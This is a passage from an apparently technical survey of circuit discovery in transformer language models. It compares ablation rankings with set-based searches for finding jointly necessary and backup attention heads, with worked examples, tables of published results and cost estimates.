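*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports similar behaviour, which it calls self-repair, in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause. The paper compares two measures of each layer's importance on 1,209 factual prompts. A layer's direct effect is what it adds to the top token's logit through the residual stream, with all other layers held fixed. Its total effect is the change in that logit when the researchers replace the layer's output and let later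 layers respond.

McGrath and colleagues expected a layer's total effect to be at least as large as its direct effect, because removing the layer should also deprive later layers of useful input. The total effect was smaller on most prompts and in most layers, for two reasons. When they removed an attention layer, a later attention layer often increased its own contribution. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the top token's logit, also lowered it less.

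In the middle layers, where self-repair was strongest, these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit. If a layer directly adds 10 to the logit, removing it would lower the logit by only about 3. A noising score would understate that layer's importance but still be above zero. McGrath and colleagues similarly point out that incomplete repair leaves some signal for automated ablation methods.

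Similar repair occurs for single heads on ordinary text. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures the effect of removing individual heads from Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training data. For many late heads, the rest of the model partly compensated for the removal, but the logits still changed by a small, noticeable amount.

*Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the repair in IOI to the two negative name movers, L10H7 and L11H10, rather than to backups. These heads normally work against the right answer, so the model can recover some of its lost performance when they do so less. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that L10H7 even starts to help once the name movers are removed, with its noising effect rising from −1.25 in the intact model to +0.27.

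### Scoring heads after removing the main ones

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the combined effect of the name movers and their backups by setting head outputs to zero. The intact model had a logit difference of 2.57.

| Heads removed | Sum of separate losses | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

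Removing either group alone has little effect, but removing both causes a loss 1.9 times the sum of the separate losses. About half of the logit difference still remains, so the 11 heads together are not strictly necessary.

Gong and colleagues also prove that some backups are invisible to any score that uses only a component's own activation, gradient and removal effect in the intact model. The proof constructs an example. Let q be 1 while the name movers are present and 0 after their removal, and let the output be

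q + (1 − q) × b

where b is the backup's activation. Add an irrelevant component n, which does not appear in the formula, and let b and n both be 1.

In the intact model, q is 1, so the output is 1 whatever the value of b. Removing b therefore changes nothing, and the slope of the output with respect to b is 1 − q = 0. The same is true of n, so every score of this kind is the same for b and n. Removing the name movers sets q to 0, which makes the output equal to b. Removing b then lowers the output from 1 to 0, while removing n still has no effect.

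Their method, conditional co-ablation (CoAx), makes this comparison in a real model. The researcher supplies a primary set P, here the three name movers, and CoAx measures how much the effect of removing each other head u grows once P is gone. If we used f to measure the effects, this growth would be

[f(P ∪ {u}) − f(P)] − f({u})

This equals the sum of all interactions that include u and at least one member of P, by the identity for sets. Interactions among members of P alone cancel. One measurement per head therefore captures three-way and higher interactions, with no need to test every subset of P.

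CoAx measures the change in the logits of all tokens instead of using f. It gives more weight to tokens to which the intact model assigns high probability, and squares the result. This works without specifying a right and a wrong answer. For the 141 candidate heads in GPT-2 small, CoAx takes 283 forward evaluations in addition to the clean run.

Gong and colleagues tested how well the method ranks the eight documented backup heads above the other 133 candidates. They used ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen head from the other 133. Ranking at random would give 0.5 on average.

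| Score | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Removal effect in the intact model | 0.603 |
| AtP\* in the intact model (best intact-model attribution score) | 0.665 |
| Removal effect after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| CoAx (growth between the two) | 0.941 |

Testing heads only after removing the name movers helps less than measuring how much each head's importance grows, because heads that were important all along still rank highly. The comparison also works with gradients, since the difference between AtP\* scores before and after the removal gave 0.938. The older scores therefore mostly failed because they used only the intact model, and scoring heads one at a time can find backups if the researcher already knows what they back up.

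The ROC-AUC depends heavily on the choice of primary set. When Gong and colleagues replaced the name movers with other sets of three heads that did similar damage, it fell to about 0.40. A partial set can be enough, since a single name mover gave 0.94, but adding four unrelated heads to the three name movers lowered the ROC-AUC to 0.74.

The impossibility proof does not rule out finding backups in the intact model by comparing heads. Heads whose output size rises and falls with that of the name movers are often backups, and ranking heads by this correlation identified backups with a ROC-AUC of 0.93. This method also requires knowing which heads are the name movers.

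Evidence from outside this circuit is weaker. In 12 tests covering four types of head in GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues measured how much each head contributed to the repair by preventing it from responding to the removal of the primary set. CoAx scores correlated positively with this contribution in 11 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, they removed four induction heads plus ten more chosen by each method. CoAx's choices did more damage than random ones in every model, averaging 6.7 times as much across model families. The figure was 6.9 for choices based on AtP\* scores from the intact model, so CoAx had no clear advantage there.

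### Three backups that barely interact

The results of the two 2026 studies seem to conflict for some of the backup heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0 interact with the name movers by at most 0.02 in either direction, so removing one of these heads has about the same effect whether or not the name movers are present. Yet CoAx, a method for finding heads whose effect grows, separates the backup heads well as a group.

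Part of the answer could be that a result for the group does not hold for every member. The other five backups do have positive interactions with the name movers, from 0.028 for L9H7 to 0.596 for L11H2, and CoAx's top eight heads include only four of the eight backups. But if three backups ranked no better than chance, the expected ROC-AUC would be at most about 0.81, well below 0.941. Gong and colleagues also divided each head's effect after the removal by its effect before, and all eight backups ranked in the top 20 by this ratio. So these three heads do seem to become more important by CoAx's measure.

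The studies also removed heads differently. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used values from counterfactual prompts, while Gong and colleagues mainly used zeros. When Gong and colleagues repeated their test with average values and with values from randomly chosen prompts, the ROC-AUC rose to 0.974 and 0.961. Recovering the group therefore doesn't depend on using zeros. This test is incomplete, though, because the random values came from ordinary IOI prompts, which repeat a name, unlike the counterfactual prompts in the other study.

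A more likely explanation is that the studies measured different things. Vaidyanathan and colleagues averaged signed changes in the logit difference, so increases on some prompts can cancel decreases on others. L10H10's average interaction is −0.015, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.016. With 1,000 prompt pairs, that interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.26, so the interaction is often much further from zero on individual prompts. CoAx squares each change before averaging, which prevents this cancellation.

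CoAx also counts changes to every token. For each documented backup head, less than 1% of the effect CoAx measures lies in the direction that separates the two names. A head's effect on the whole output can therefore grow while its effect on the logit difference stays the same.

Removing the name movers cannot change L9H0's input or output, because two of them are in its own layer and the third is in the next layer. Its importance could change only if later layers treated the same output differently. Wang and colleagues chose the eight backups by how strongly each head directly affected the logits once the name movers were removed. They didn't require this effect to have grown, so a head labelled "backup" does not necessarily take over.

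The difference in measures seems to explain more than the difference in interventions, but neither study reports testing these three heads with both kinds of replacement value and both measures, which would settle the question.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen and colleagues use logic gates to describe how a unit's effect on the output depends on the combination of edges leading into it. Besides AND and OR gates, they define an ADDER gate, in which each input contributes separately and the effects add up.

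Chen and colleagues looked for these gates in GPT-2 small by building two circuits with about the same number of edges, one by noising and one by denoising. They classified edges that appeared only in the noising circuit as AND, those only in the denoising circuit as OR, and those in both as ADDER. The circuits need to be similar in size because a larger noising circuit would contain extra ADDER edges missing from the denoising circuit, and the method would misclassify these as AND.

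They then checked the labels on IOI by removing one or two edges into the same unit and measuring the change in KL divergence:

- For AND gates, removing one edge did about as much damage as removing two.
- For OR gates, removing one edge did little.
- For ADDER gates, removing two edges did much more damage than removing one.

The gates also matched earlier findings about the heads. The inputs to an OR gate almost always came from heads with the same function, which fits the idea that these heads can replace each other. AND gates usually combined heads with different functions. ADDER gates contributed the most to the output, so scoring edges separately should work for much of what the model does on this task.

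It is harder to say how common each gate is, because the proportions found depend on the search method as well as on the model. ACDC found nearly equal numbers of all three, while Edge Pruning found many more ADDER edges than the others.

Chen and colleagues recommend using noising and denoising together, because each alone misses one kind of gate. At the same number of edges, removing the combined circuits did more damage than removing circuits built by noising alone, and the difference was largest for EAP. But adding the two kinds of score would still miss the example where any two of three components are enough, because every score there is zero. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their three gates leave out some relationships, such as XOR, where the output is on only when exactly one of two inputs is on.

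The sign of an interaction doesn't identify the gate either. Negative name mover L10H7 harms the behaviour, and removing S-inhibition head L8H6 halves that harm. The two heads are therefore closer to an AND gate than to substitutes, but removing both gives a positive interaction of 0.63, as an OR gate would. The sign is reversed because the effect they produce together is harmful.

### When separate effects do add up

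Researchers who use attribution scores have a good reply to all this, which is that interactions are sometimes small enough to ignore. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that a head's interaction with the rest of the model equals

δₐᵀ H δᵣ

where δₐ is the change in the head's output between the two prompts, δᵣ is the change in everything that goes around it, and H is the average curvature of the later computation. The interaction is therefore zero if either change is zero or if the later computation is linear over the relevant range. It is also zero if the later computation is nonlinear but handles the two changes separately and adds the results.

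Closer prompts help because the interaction depends on the product of two changes. Suppose the metric is a + b + ab, with a and b both 1 on the clean prompt. If both are 0 on the counterfactual prompt, a has a noising effect of 2 and a denoising effect of 1, so the interaction, which is the difference between them, is 1. If both are 0.9 on the counterfactual prompt, the effects are 0.20 and 0.19. The noising effect is then 10 times smaller and the interaction 100 times smaller.

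Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the noising and denoising rankings of all heads on several tasks:

| Task | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI, names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Completing a range of years | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI, three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI, three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
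| Completing a range of years | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

In the agreement task, the two prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, and the rankings are almost identical. On IOI in GPT-2 small, changing the counterfactual from swapped names to unrelated ones lowers the correlation from 0.919 to 0.509. These correlations weight every head equally, including the many with almost no effect, so a low value may exaggerate the disagreement about the most important heads.

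Using closer prompts changes what the scores measure. Swapping the names leaves the repetition in place, so the two rankings agree partly because neither tests the heads that detect repetition. Small interactions between pairs of components can also add up in a large set.

Researchers test these methods partly on models whose components barely interact. Tracr, for example, converts short programs into transformers, so the right circuit is known in advance. It stores each variable in a separate part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no interaction larger than 0.00001 in 99 of 129 Tracr models. A scoring method can therefore do well on most of these models without showing that it can handle backups or other interactions in a trained language model.

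## Does searching over sets find jointly necessary components?

A search over sets can find jointly necessary components, but it can also miss them as completely as a ranking does. The outcome depends mostly on where the search starts and what it preserves. An example model with four components shows why.

### Four procedures on one example

Suppose that A and B back each other up, C matters a little and D does not matter at all.

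| Components removed | Behaviour lost |
|---|---|
| A, B or D alone | 0 |
| C alone | 1 |
| A and B | 10 |
| A, B and C | 11 |

Removing C always adds 1 to the loss and removing D always adds 0, so removing A and C together gives a loss of 1. We count the behaviour as lost once the loss reaches 5. A and B are jointly necessary because removing both gives a loss of 10, while keeping either one preserves the behaviour.

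Top-2 selection picks C first. The other three components all score 0, so the second pick is arbitrary, and removing C and any one of them loses only 1.

Forward greedy search also takes C first. It then measures again, but adding A, B or D to C gains nothing, so it faces the same three-way tie. It does better than the ranking only if it continues. Once it happens to pick A, adding B gains 10, so it picks B next. With three picks and random tie-breaking, forward greedy search finds the pair two times out of three, and top-3 selection finds it one time out of three. In a model with 144 heads, of which 141 were like D, the search would need 48 arbitrary picks on average to reach A or B. (Real measurements are rarely tied exactly, so noise and small unrelated effects would decide the order.)

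The usual version of backward elimination, which ACDC follows, starts from the intact model and preserves the behaviour. It goes through the components in order and permanently removes each one if the total loss stays below 5. It removes A, which causes no loss. It keeps B, because removing B as well would raise the loss to 10. It then removes C and D, which raises the loss to only 1. B alone is therefore sufficient, with a faithfulness of 1 − 1/11 = 0.91. But removing B from the intact model causes no loss, because A compensates.

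The other version preserves the damage. It starts with all four components removed, which loses 11, and puts each one back for good if the loss stays at 5 or more:

1. Restoring A cuts the loss to 1, so A stays out.
2. Restoring B also cuts the loss to 1, so B stays out.
3. Restoring C leaves a loss of 10, so C goes back.
4. Restoring D leaves a loss of 10, so D goes back.

The components still missing at the end are A and B, and every other order of testing gives the same answer.

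| Procedure | Set found | Loss from removing the set | Loss from removing everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-2 selection | C and one of A, B or D | 1 | 0 or 10 |
| Forward greedy search, two picks | C and one of A, B or D | 1 | 0 or 10 |
| Elimination that preserves the behaviour | A or B | 0 | 1 |
| Elimination that preserves the damage | A and B | 10 | 1 |

Both kinds of elimination test each component once, so finding the pair takes no more runs than missing it.

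Chen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about whole families of methods. In their noising version, greedy search and trained masks find only some of the edges of an OR gate, and gradient-based rankings find none. In their denoising version, which looks for the edges that must stay corrupted to keep the output wrong, all three find the complete OR gate, but greedy search and masks find only some of the edges of an AND gate. Elimination that preserves the damage has the same weakness. If a behaviour needs two components, removing either one is enough to lose it, so the search puts the other one back.

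A ranking can also start from the damaged model. Restoring A or B alone brings back 10, restoring C brings back 1 and restoring D brings back nothing, so a ranking by denoising effect would put A and B first. The search has an advantage when the redundancy is more complicated. In the earlier example, where any two of A, B and C are enough for the behaviour, every noising and denoising effect is 0. Elimination that preserves the damage restores A, because one component is not enough for the behaviour, but it cannot then restore B or C, because two components would be. This leaves B and C, which are jointly necessary. The other two pairs are also jointly necessary, and the search would find them if it tested the components in other orders.

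### Why starting with everything removed is risky

In the example with A, B, C and D, f is monotone, meaning that removing more components never does less damage. This isn't always true of real models. In GPT-2 small, patching all 144 heads did less damage on IOI than patching only the 26 in the circuit.

Suppose a fifth component, E, works against the behaviour, and removing it reduces the loss by 7. Removing all five components then causes a loss of 11 − 7 = 4. This is below the threshold, so the elimination cannot start, even though removing only A and B would cause a loss of 10.

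If removing E reduces the loss by 5.5 instead, the search can start but goes wrong later. Removing everything causes a loss of 5.5, and A and B stay removed as before. Restoring C would cut the loss to 4.5, so C stays removed too. The search then restores D and E and ends with A, B and C removed. It includes C in this set only because it tested C while E was missing.

A second pass corrects the mistake, since restoring C now leaves a loss of 10. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* proves that repeating elimination until no single change is possible produces a locally minimal set, and that the number of tests grows at most with the square of the number of components. The paper proves this for sufficient circuits, but the same argument works for the condition "removing this set loses at least 5". A locally minimal set for that condition is jointly necessary by definition, because restoring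 any one member brings the loss below 5.

Repeated passes can still stop at a set that is larger than necessary. In a toy circuit from the same paper, six components each produce a bit, and the output is 1 when an odd number of those bits are 1. The first component computes the right answer, while the second and third produce identical bits that cancel. A circuit made of these three gives the right answer. Removing any one of them breaks it, but removing the second and third together does not, so a search that changes one component at a time cannot get from these three to the first alone.

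The search also has a problem with behaviours that depend on a long chain of heads. When every head is missing, restoring one rarely brings back the behaviour, so the search restores head after head. The order of testing can then strongly affect which heads stay out.

It is safer to start from a smaller set of components when patching that set is already known to destroy the behaviour. For IOI, the 26 heads of the hand-made circuit would be a better start than all 144, because patching them does more damage. The search can then find only jointly necessary sets that lie inside the circuit.

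### What greedy search guarantees

Forward greedy search comes with a mathematical guarantee, but only when components contribute enough separately. The submodularity ratio γ measures this. It is the largest number up to 1 for which

Σ [f(L ∪ {i}) − f(L)] ≥ γ · [f(L ∪ T) − f(L)]

holds for every set L that the search might have reached and every set T of up to k further components, where the sum covers each component i in T. The left side adds up what the members of T contribute one at a time, and the bracket on the right is what they contribute together. When effects add up exactly, γ is 1.

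If f is also monotone and starts at 0, then the greedy set G and the best set O, both with k components, satisfy

f(G) ≥ (1 − e^(−γ)) · f(O)

At any step, adding all of O to the current set would at least close the remaining gap to f(O), because f is monotone. By the definition of γ, the separate gains of O's members add up to at least γ times that gap, so the best single gain is at least γ/k of it. Each step leaves at most 1 − γ/k of the gap, so k steps leave at most (1 − γ/k)^k of the initial gap, which is never more than e^(−γ). With γ = 1, the greedy set achieves at least 63% of the best possible loss. With γ = 0.5, the guarantee falls to 39%.

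For the backup pair, take L as the empty set and T as A and B. Their separate gains are 0 and their joint gain is 10, so γ is 0 and the guarantee is 1 − e⁰ = 0. In the example, two greedy picks reach a loss of 1, while the best pair reaches 10. This gap would grow without limit if the joint gain of A and B increased.

Partial backups weaken the guarantee but don't remove it. In Gong and colleagues' results for the 11 name movers and backups in GPT-2 small, the separate losses add up to 0.67 and the joint loss is 1.30. γ is therefore at most 0.52 for sets of this size, which would guarantee at most 40% of the best loss. Even this guarantee requires f to be monotone, and f is not monotone when researchers patch heads on IOI.

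Li and colleagues state the guarantee in their paper on BUC, which combines a shortlist of heads with forward greedy search, but they say it does not cover BUC itself. The theorem applies to a simpler objective that adds up the raw effects of ablation and patching. BUC's own objective penalises overshooting and is not monotone, since Li and colleagues observed that adding some heads lowered it. Greedy search came close to the best set in a pool of eight heads, but they note that this does not guarantee the same for the full pool of candidates.

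The theorem also concerns only the size of the loss, so a greedy set could reach 63% of the best loss, or all of it, and still include members that add nothing to the loss.

### How breaking sets determine the smallest circuit

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* connects the sets whose removal destroys a behaviour with the circuits that preserve it. It defines a blocking set as a group of components whose removal breaks every circuit. If adding components never breaks a working circuit, a blocking set is the same as a group whose removal breaks the full model. A hitting set for a collection of groups contains at least one member of each group.

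The paper proves that, under this condition, the smallest hitting set of all the blocking sets is a smallest sufficient circuit. In the example, every blocking set contains both A and B, so either component alone hits them all and is a smallest sufficient circuit.

A circuit is sufficient exactly when it includes at least one component from every blocking set. If it includes none from some blocking set, removing everything outside the circuit removes that whole set and breaks the behaviour. If it includes at least one from every blocking set, the components outside the circuit do not include a whole blocking set, so removing them leaves the behaviour intact.

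The theorem also holds in reverse, so the smallest hitting set of all the sufficient circuits is a smallest blocking set. A and B are each sufficient alone, so a hitting set must contain both, and removing both is the smallest way to destroy the behaviour.

This explains why small sufficient circuits tend to leave out backups. Under the same condition, a set of two or more components is jointly necessary exactly when it is a blocking set that contains no smaller blocking set. A sufficient circuit needs only one member from each such set. A full list of the minimal blocking sets therefore determines the smallest circuits, but one sufficient circuit does not determine the list. For example, if a search returns B, we cannot tell from this result whether B is necessary alone or has a backup.

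The paper turns the theorem into an algorithm:

1. Test the removal of every single component, and record those that break the behaviour.
2. Find the smallest hitting set of everything recorded so far, and stop if it is a sufficient circuit.
3. Otherwise, test every pair that does not contain a recorded set, then every triple, and so on, repeating step 2 after each size.

In the example, this takes four tests of single components and six tests of pairs, which reveal A and B. The number of tests grows quickly with model size, and GPT-2 small's 144 heads already form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Even a partial list helps, because the size of its smallest hitting set is a lower limit on the size of any sufficient circuit. When tests on small image classifiers removed up to three units at a time, the circuit found by ordinary elimination was sometimes as small as this limit, which proves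 that no smaller sufficient circuit exists.

The paper also gives a way to make the condition hold, which is to require a circuit to work for every input in a range and for every value the missing components could take on inputs from a range at least as wide. Restoring a component then gives it one of the allowed values, so adding components cannot break the circuit. One pass of elimination is then enough to find a circuit from which no group of components can be removed without breaking it.

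Proving that a circuit meets such a requirement takes much longer than testing it on samples. For the requirement about inputs alone, finding a provably correct circuit took between 180 and 2,971 seconds on average, depending on the classifier, while finding a circuit using samples took less than a third of a second. No current verification tool can produce such proofs for large language models.

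### What no efficient algorithm can promise

Better search methods will not remove the difficulty entirely. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how hard it is to answer questions about circuits in multilayer perceptrons, with single neurons as components. One question is whether a network has a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on one particular input.

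Many versions of this question are NP-hard. Some belong to a class that computer scientists believe is harder still, where even checking a proposed answer can be intractable. This can happen when a circuit has to match the network on every possible input. The problem can remain hard even for shallow networks.

Many of the questions also remain hard when an approximate answer is enough. Adolfi and colleagues considered algorithms that find a circuit at most a fixed number of neurons larger than the smallest one, algorithms that get within any chosen percentage of the smallest size, and algorithms that may occasionally fail. If standard conjectures in complexity theory hold, no efficient algorithm of any of these kinds works for every network.

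These are worst-case results, so they cover even networks designed to defeat a search. They do not show that the circuits of trained language models are equally hard to find, although Adolfi and colleagues argue that the mixed record of existing methods is consistent with real difficulty. The results also do not rule out algorithms with more modest aims. For example, repeated elimination finds a locally minimal set in any model if its starting set meets the condition.

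Adolfi and colleagues show that it is tractable to find a quasi-minimal circuit, which is a sufficient circuit with at least one component whose removal breaks it. If components are added to an empty circuit one at a time, in any order, the behaviour must appear at some point. A binary search finds that point in about 8 tests for 144 heads.

In the example, adding the components in the order C, D, A, B gives a circuit of C, D and A, with A as the breaking point. But A is necessary only in that circuit, because B replaces it when A is removed from the full model.

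### Looking for backups outside a circuit

Wang and colleagues designed their completeness test to catch circuits that leave out a backup. For a circuit S and any part K of it, they remove K from both the circuit and the full model, then compare the two:

incompleteness = |m(S ∖ K) − m(M ∖ K)|

A complete circuit should have low incompleteness for every choice of K. In the example, suppose S and K both contain only B. Removing K leaves an empty circuit that scores 0, while the full model still scores 11 because A takes over. The incompleteness is therefore 11, which shows that S is missing the backup, A. For a circuit containing both A and B, the incompleteness is at most 1 for any K, which is C's contribution.

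The IOI circuit has too many possible choices of K to test them all, so Wang and colleagues tried ten random subsets, whole classes of heads such as the name movers, and ten sets built by greedy search. The greedy search chose heads one at a time to maximise the incompleteness.

The random subsets and the classes all scored low, which suggested that the circuit was complete. The greedy search found sets that scored up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. These sets usually mixed heads from several classes, so testing one class at a time would not have found them. Greedy search can miss the worst set, so the true maximum may be higher.

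Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit that left out the backups, the negative name movers and some of the heads that detect repetition. It was about as faithful as the full circuit. Testing random subsets and whole classes was enough to show that it was incomplete, so these easier tests do detect large omissions. But under greedy search, the two circuits had similarly high scores.

A high score means that the circuit and the model respond differently to losing K. We cannot tell from the score which heads outside the circuit are responsible or, since the formula takes an absolute value, whether the circuit or the model did better.

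Their minimality test checks whether each head in the circuit matters once some other part of the circuit has been removed. Every head passed, changing the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value. This is evidence that no head is completely irrelevant, even if removing it from the intact model has no effect. It does not show that the 26 heads are jointly necessary, because the test does not check whether the behaviour would survive if one head were left in place and the rest removed.

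### Measuring every subset of five heads

A researcher can measure every combination of components in a very small set. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) did this for heads in three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks included arithmetic, comparing numbers, and questions about digits, dates and times. Quirke first removed heads one at a time by setting their outputs to zero, and measured the drop in the log-probability of the right answer. Quirke then ranked the heads by how much more they affected one type of task than any other, and kept the top five for each model and task.

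Five heads have 31 non-empty subsets, and Quirke measured the effect of removing each one. This gives every interaction among the five, as well as the effect of leaving any one of them in place. Some sets turned out to depend mainly on one head. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing head L23H12 alone lowered the log-probability of the right answer to arithmetic questions by 0.258, compared with 0.364 for all five heads. Other sets combined several smaller effects, as these results for questions about digits show:

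| Model | Sum of the five separate losses | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.72 | 0.54 |

In all three models, the joint loss is smaller than the sum, so the heads overlap slightly. Backups would make the joint loss larger than the sum. In Llama, Quirke found that the heads matter at different times. Restoring L0H5's output while the model processed the question repaired all the damage from removing that head. For L28H19, restoring the output at the answer repaired the damage. Heads that work at different times are less likely to be substitutes.

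Removing these five heads from Llama also falls well short of destroying the behaviour. A drop of 0.55 in log-probability leaves the right answer with about 58% of its original probability. In a separate check of the model's answers, removing the heads lowered accuracy by 7.5 percentage points.

Measuring every subset of a chosen set is the most thorough test available for that set, but it can't find components outside it. Quirke chose the five heads by their separate effects, so a pair like A and B would have been left out.

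Quirke also removed random sets of 32 heads and used a regression to identify the important ones. This recovered the dominant head for arithmetic in Qwen and the top head for digits in Llama, but not all of the five-head sets. Removing random sets can reveal joint effects in principle, but in this experiment it did not reliably recover heads with weaker effects.

### When removing more heads does less damage

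Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, studied it in Gemma-2-9B using prompts that gave the model one of three personalities. One agreed out of warmth, one flattered people to gain approval, and one agreed to avoid conflict. The researchers set the outputs of selected heads to zero and measured the KL divergence from the model's normal predictions.

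With the warm personality, removing six high-priority heads together gave a divergence of 0.0057, about the same as the average for removing just one of them. Their separate effects added up to 0.0322. For some pairs, removing both heads did less damage than removing one. Removing L22H11 alone gave a divergence of 0.011, but removing it with L22H10 gave only 0.004.

When removing two heads together has a smaller effect than removing one of them alone, this suggests that removing the second head cancels part of the damage from removing the first. Jain and colleagues describe such pairs as backups that compensate for each other, but removing two backups together would have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects.

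KL divergence makes these results harder to interpret because, for small changes, it grows roughly with the square of the change in the logits. If removing either of two heads shifts the logits by the same amount in the same direction, removing both doubles the shift and roughly quadruples the divergence, to twice the sum of the separate values. If the shifts are in opposite directions, the joint divergence can be close to zero. Both results can occur when the changes in the logits add, without any interaction between the heads.

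Three pairs of heads that Jain and colleagues call synergistic had joint effects between 1.4 and 1.7 times the sum of their individual effects. Ratios in this range could arise if the heads' logit changes simply added. Measuring the change in a logit difference would better show whether these heads interact.

Removing a group of ten heads gave a much larger divergence of 0.070 for the warm personality, close to the sum of the separate effects. But this was 4.4% of the effect of removing a full layer's output, and the figure was below 2% for the other two personalities. These heads are therefore not jointly necessary for the model's behaviour with these prompts, since most of the effect remains without them.

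### When a ranking finds heads that are necessary together

Heads with high individual scores can also be necessary as a group. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3-70B on sequences that follow one of two rules. In an ABA sequence the third item repeats the first, and in an ABB sequence it repeats the second. Given two examples made of random words, the model completed a third sequence correctly 95% of the time.

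They looked for three kinds of attention head. The first kind represents each word by its role in the pattern, the second predicts which role comes next, and the third retrieves the word that fills that role. They patched one head at a time from a second prompt and scored each head by how far the patch moved the model's answer from the right word to the other word in the unfinished sequence. For the first two kinds, the second prompt followed the other rule but had the same right answer, so patching a head that carries roles rather than words should move the answer to the other word. For the third kind, the second prompt kept the rule and swapped the two words.

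They then removed heads cumulatively, starting with the highest-scoring, using different prompts from those used for scoring. For all three kinds, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. As a control, they removed the lowest-scoring head in the same layer in place of each high-scoring one, and had to remove almost all the heads to get the same result.

This is good evidence that a ranking can find a set whose removal destroys a behaviour. It also shows that no backup components outside the set could maintain the behaviour. The ranking probably worked because the important heads, unlike A and B in the example, had visible effects when patched alone.

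Yang and colleagues conclude that the heads are necessary and sufficient. The evidence for necessity is strong, but it applies to each group as a whole. A cumulative test compares sets that differ only by the last head added, so it does not show what would happen if the researchers left one of the earlier heads in place. The three groups combined cannot be jointly necessary either, because removing any one group already destroys the behaviour. The evidence for sufficiency comes from patching heads while the rest of the model runs normally, which does not test whether the heads could do the task by themselves.

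### Which test supports which claim

These experiments all remove several components at once, but they support different claims. For a set S of k components, the main options are:

| Test | Model variants to run | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all of S | 1 | The behaviour needs at least part of S |
| Remove S cumulatively, in ranked order | k | Some set near the top of the ranking destroys the behaviour |
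| Remove all of S, then leave each member in place in turn | k + 1 | S is jointly necessary |
| Remove every subset of S | 2ᵏ − 1 | S is jointly necessary, and no smaller group inside it destroys the behaviour |
| Remove everything outside S | 1 | S is sufficient |
| Remove the same part K from S and from the full model | 2 for each K | Nothing outside S compensates for the loss of K |

All of these claims depend on how much loss counts as losing the behaviour. In the example, A and B are jointly necessary with a threshold of 5. With a threshold of 10.5, removing A and B is no longer enough to lose the behaviour, and the jointly necessary set becomes A, B and C. Reporting the measured losses as well as the conclusion lets readers apply a different threshold.

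A ranking can also supply the starting set for a search. Cumulative removal, as Yang and colleagues used it, finds a set whose removal destroys the behaviour, without starting from a model with every component removed. The search can then restore members that are not needed, one at a time, until restoring any remaining member would bring the behaviour back. The final pass tests each remaining member once, so it also completes the test for joint necessity. For a set of 26 heads, that test takes 27 variants of the model, while measuring every subset would take about 67 million.

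## Which approach finds better sets, and at what cost?

In the direct comparisons so far, searching over sets usually beats ranking components by their exact individual effects, but often by only a few per cent. The running times differ much more, from minutes to hours for the same set of heads.

### Counting the runs

Suppose a researcher wants to choose k = 10 of the N = 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small. For one prompt pair, the basic options compare as follows:

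| Method | Cost per prompt pair | With 144 heads and k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 2 forward passes and 1 backward pass | 3 passes |
| Exact scoring of every head | N runs | 144 runs |
| Forward greedy search | kN − k(k − 1)/2 runs | 1,395 runs |
| Testing every set of k heads | N! / (k!(N − k)!) runs | about 7.7 × 10¹⁴ runs |

At a thousand runs per second, testing every set would take over 24,000 years for a single prompt pair. Greedy search takes about ten times as long as exact scoring here, because it tests nearly all the heads again for each one it adds. Searching over edges instead of heads takes many more runs. Greedily choosing 100 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges takes about 3.2 million runs per pair.

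Integrated gradients need more passes than plain attribution patching, but the number of passes still doesn't depend on the number of components. Mueller and colleagues used five steps along the path between the two prompts, which takes about five times as many passes. A variant that moves the activations of one layer at a time multiplies the number of passes again by the number of layers.

Limiting greedy search to a shortlist of heads can greatly reduce the number of tests it needs. Balanced utility causal selection (BUC), the method of Li and colleagues, takes at most 702 tests to choose up to 12 heads in Pythia-410M, including the tests of individual heads and the greedy search. That is about 85% fewer than the 4,542 tests of a greedy search over all 384 heads. Each test takes four runs per prompt pair, because BUC both ablates and patches the heads on each of the two prompts.

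### Ranking, greedy search and a trained mask on the same heads

Vig and colleagues made the first of these comparisons in 2020, on the attention heads behind gender bias in GPT-2. On WinoBias, a collection of sentences like the one about the nurse and the farmer, patching ten heads chosen by greedy search matched the effect of patching all 144 heads in GPT-2 small. The first six heads chosen were in layers 4 and 5. In the four model sizes they tested, between 4% and 8% of the heads were enough to match the full effect.

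Many of the other 134 heads counteract the ten. Vig and colleagues also found that the heads' effects are nearly additive. The joint effect of patching every head differed from the sum of the individual effects by between 0.7% and 11.3%. When effects are this close to additive, ranking heads by their individual effects should work nearly as well as searching over sets.

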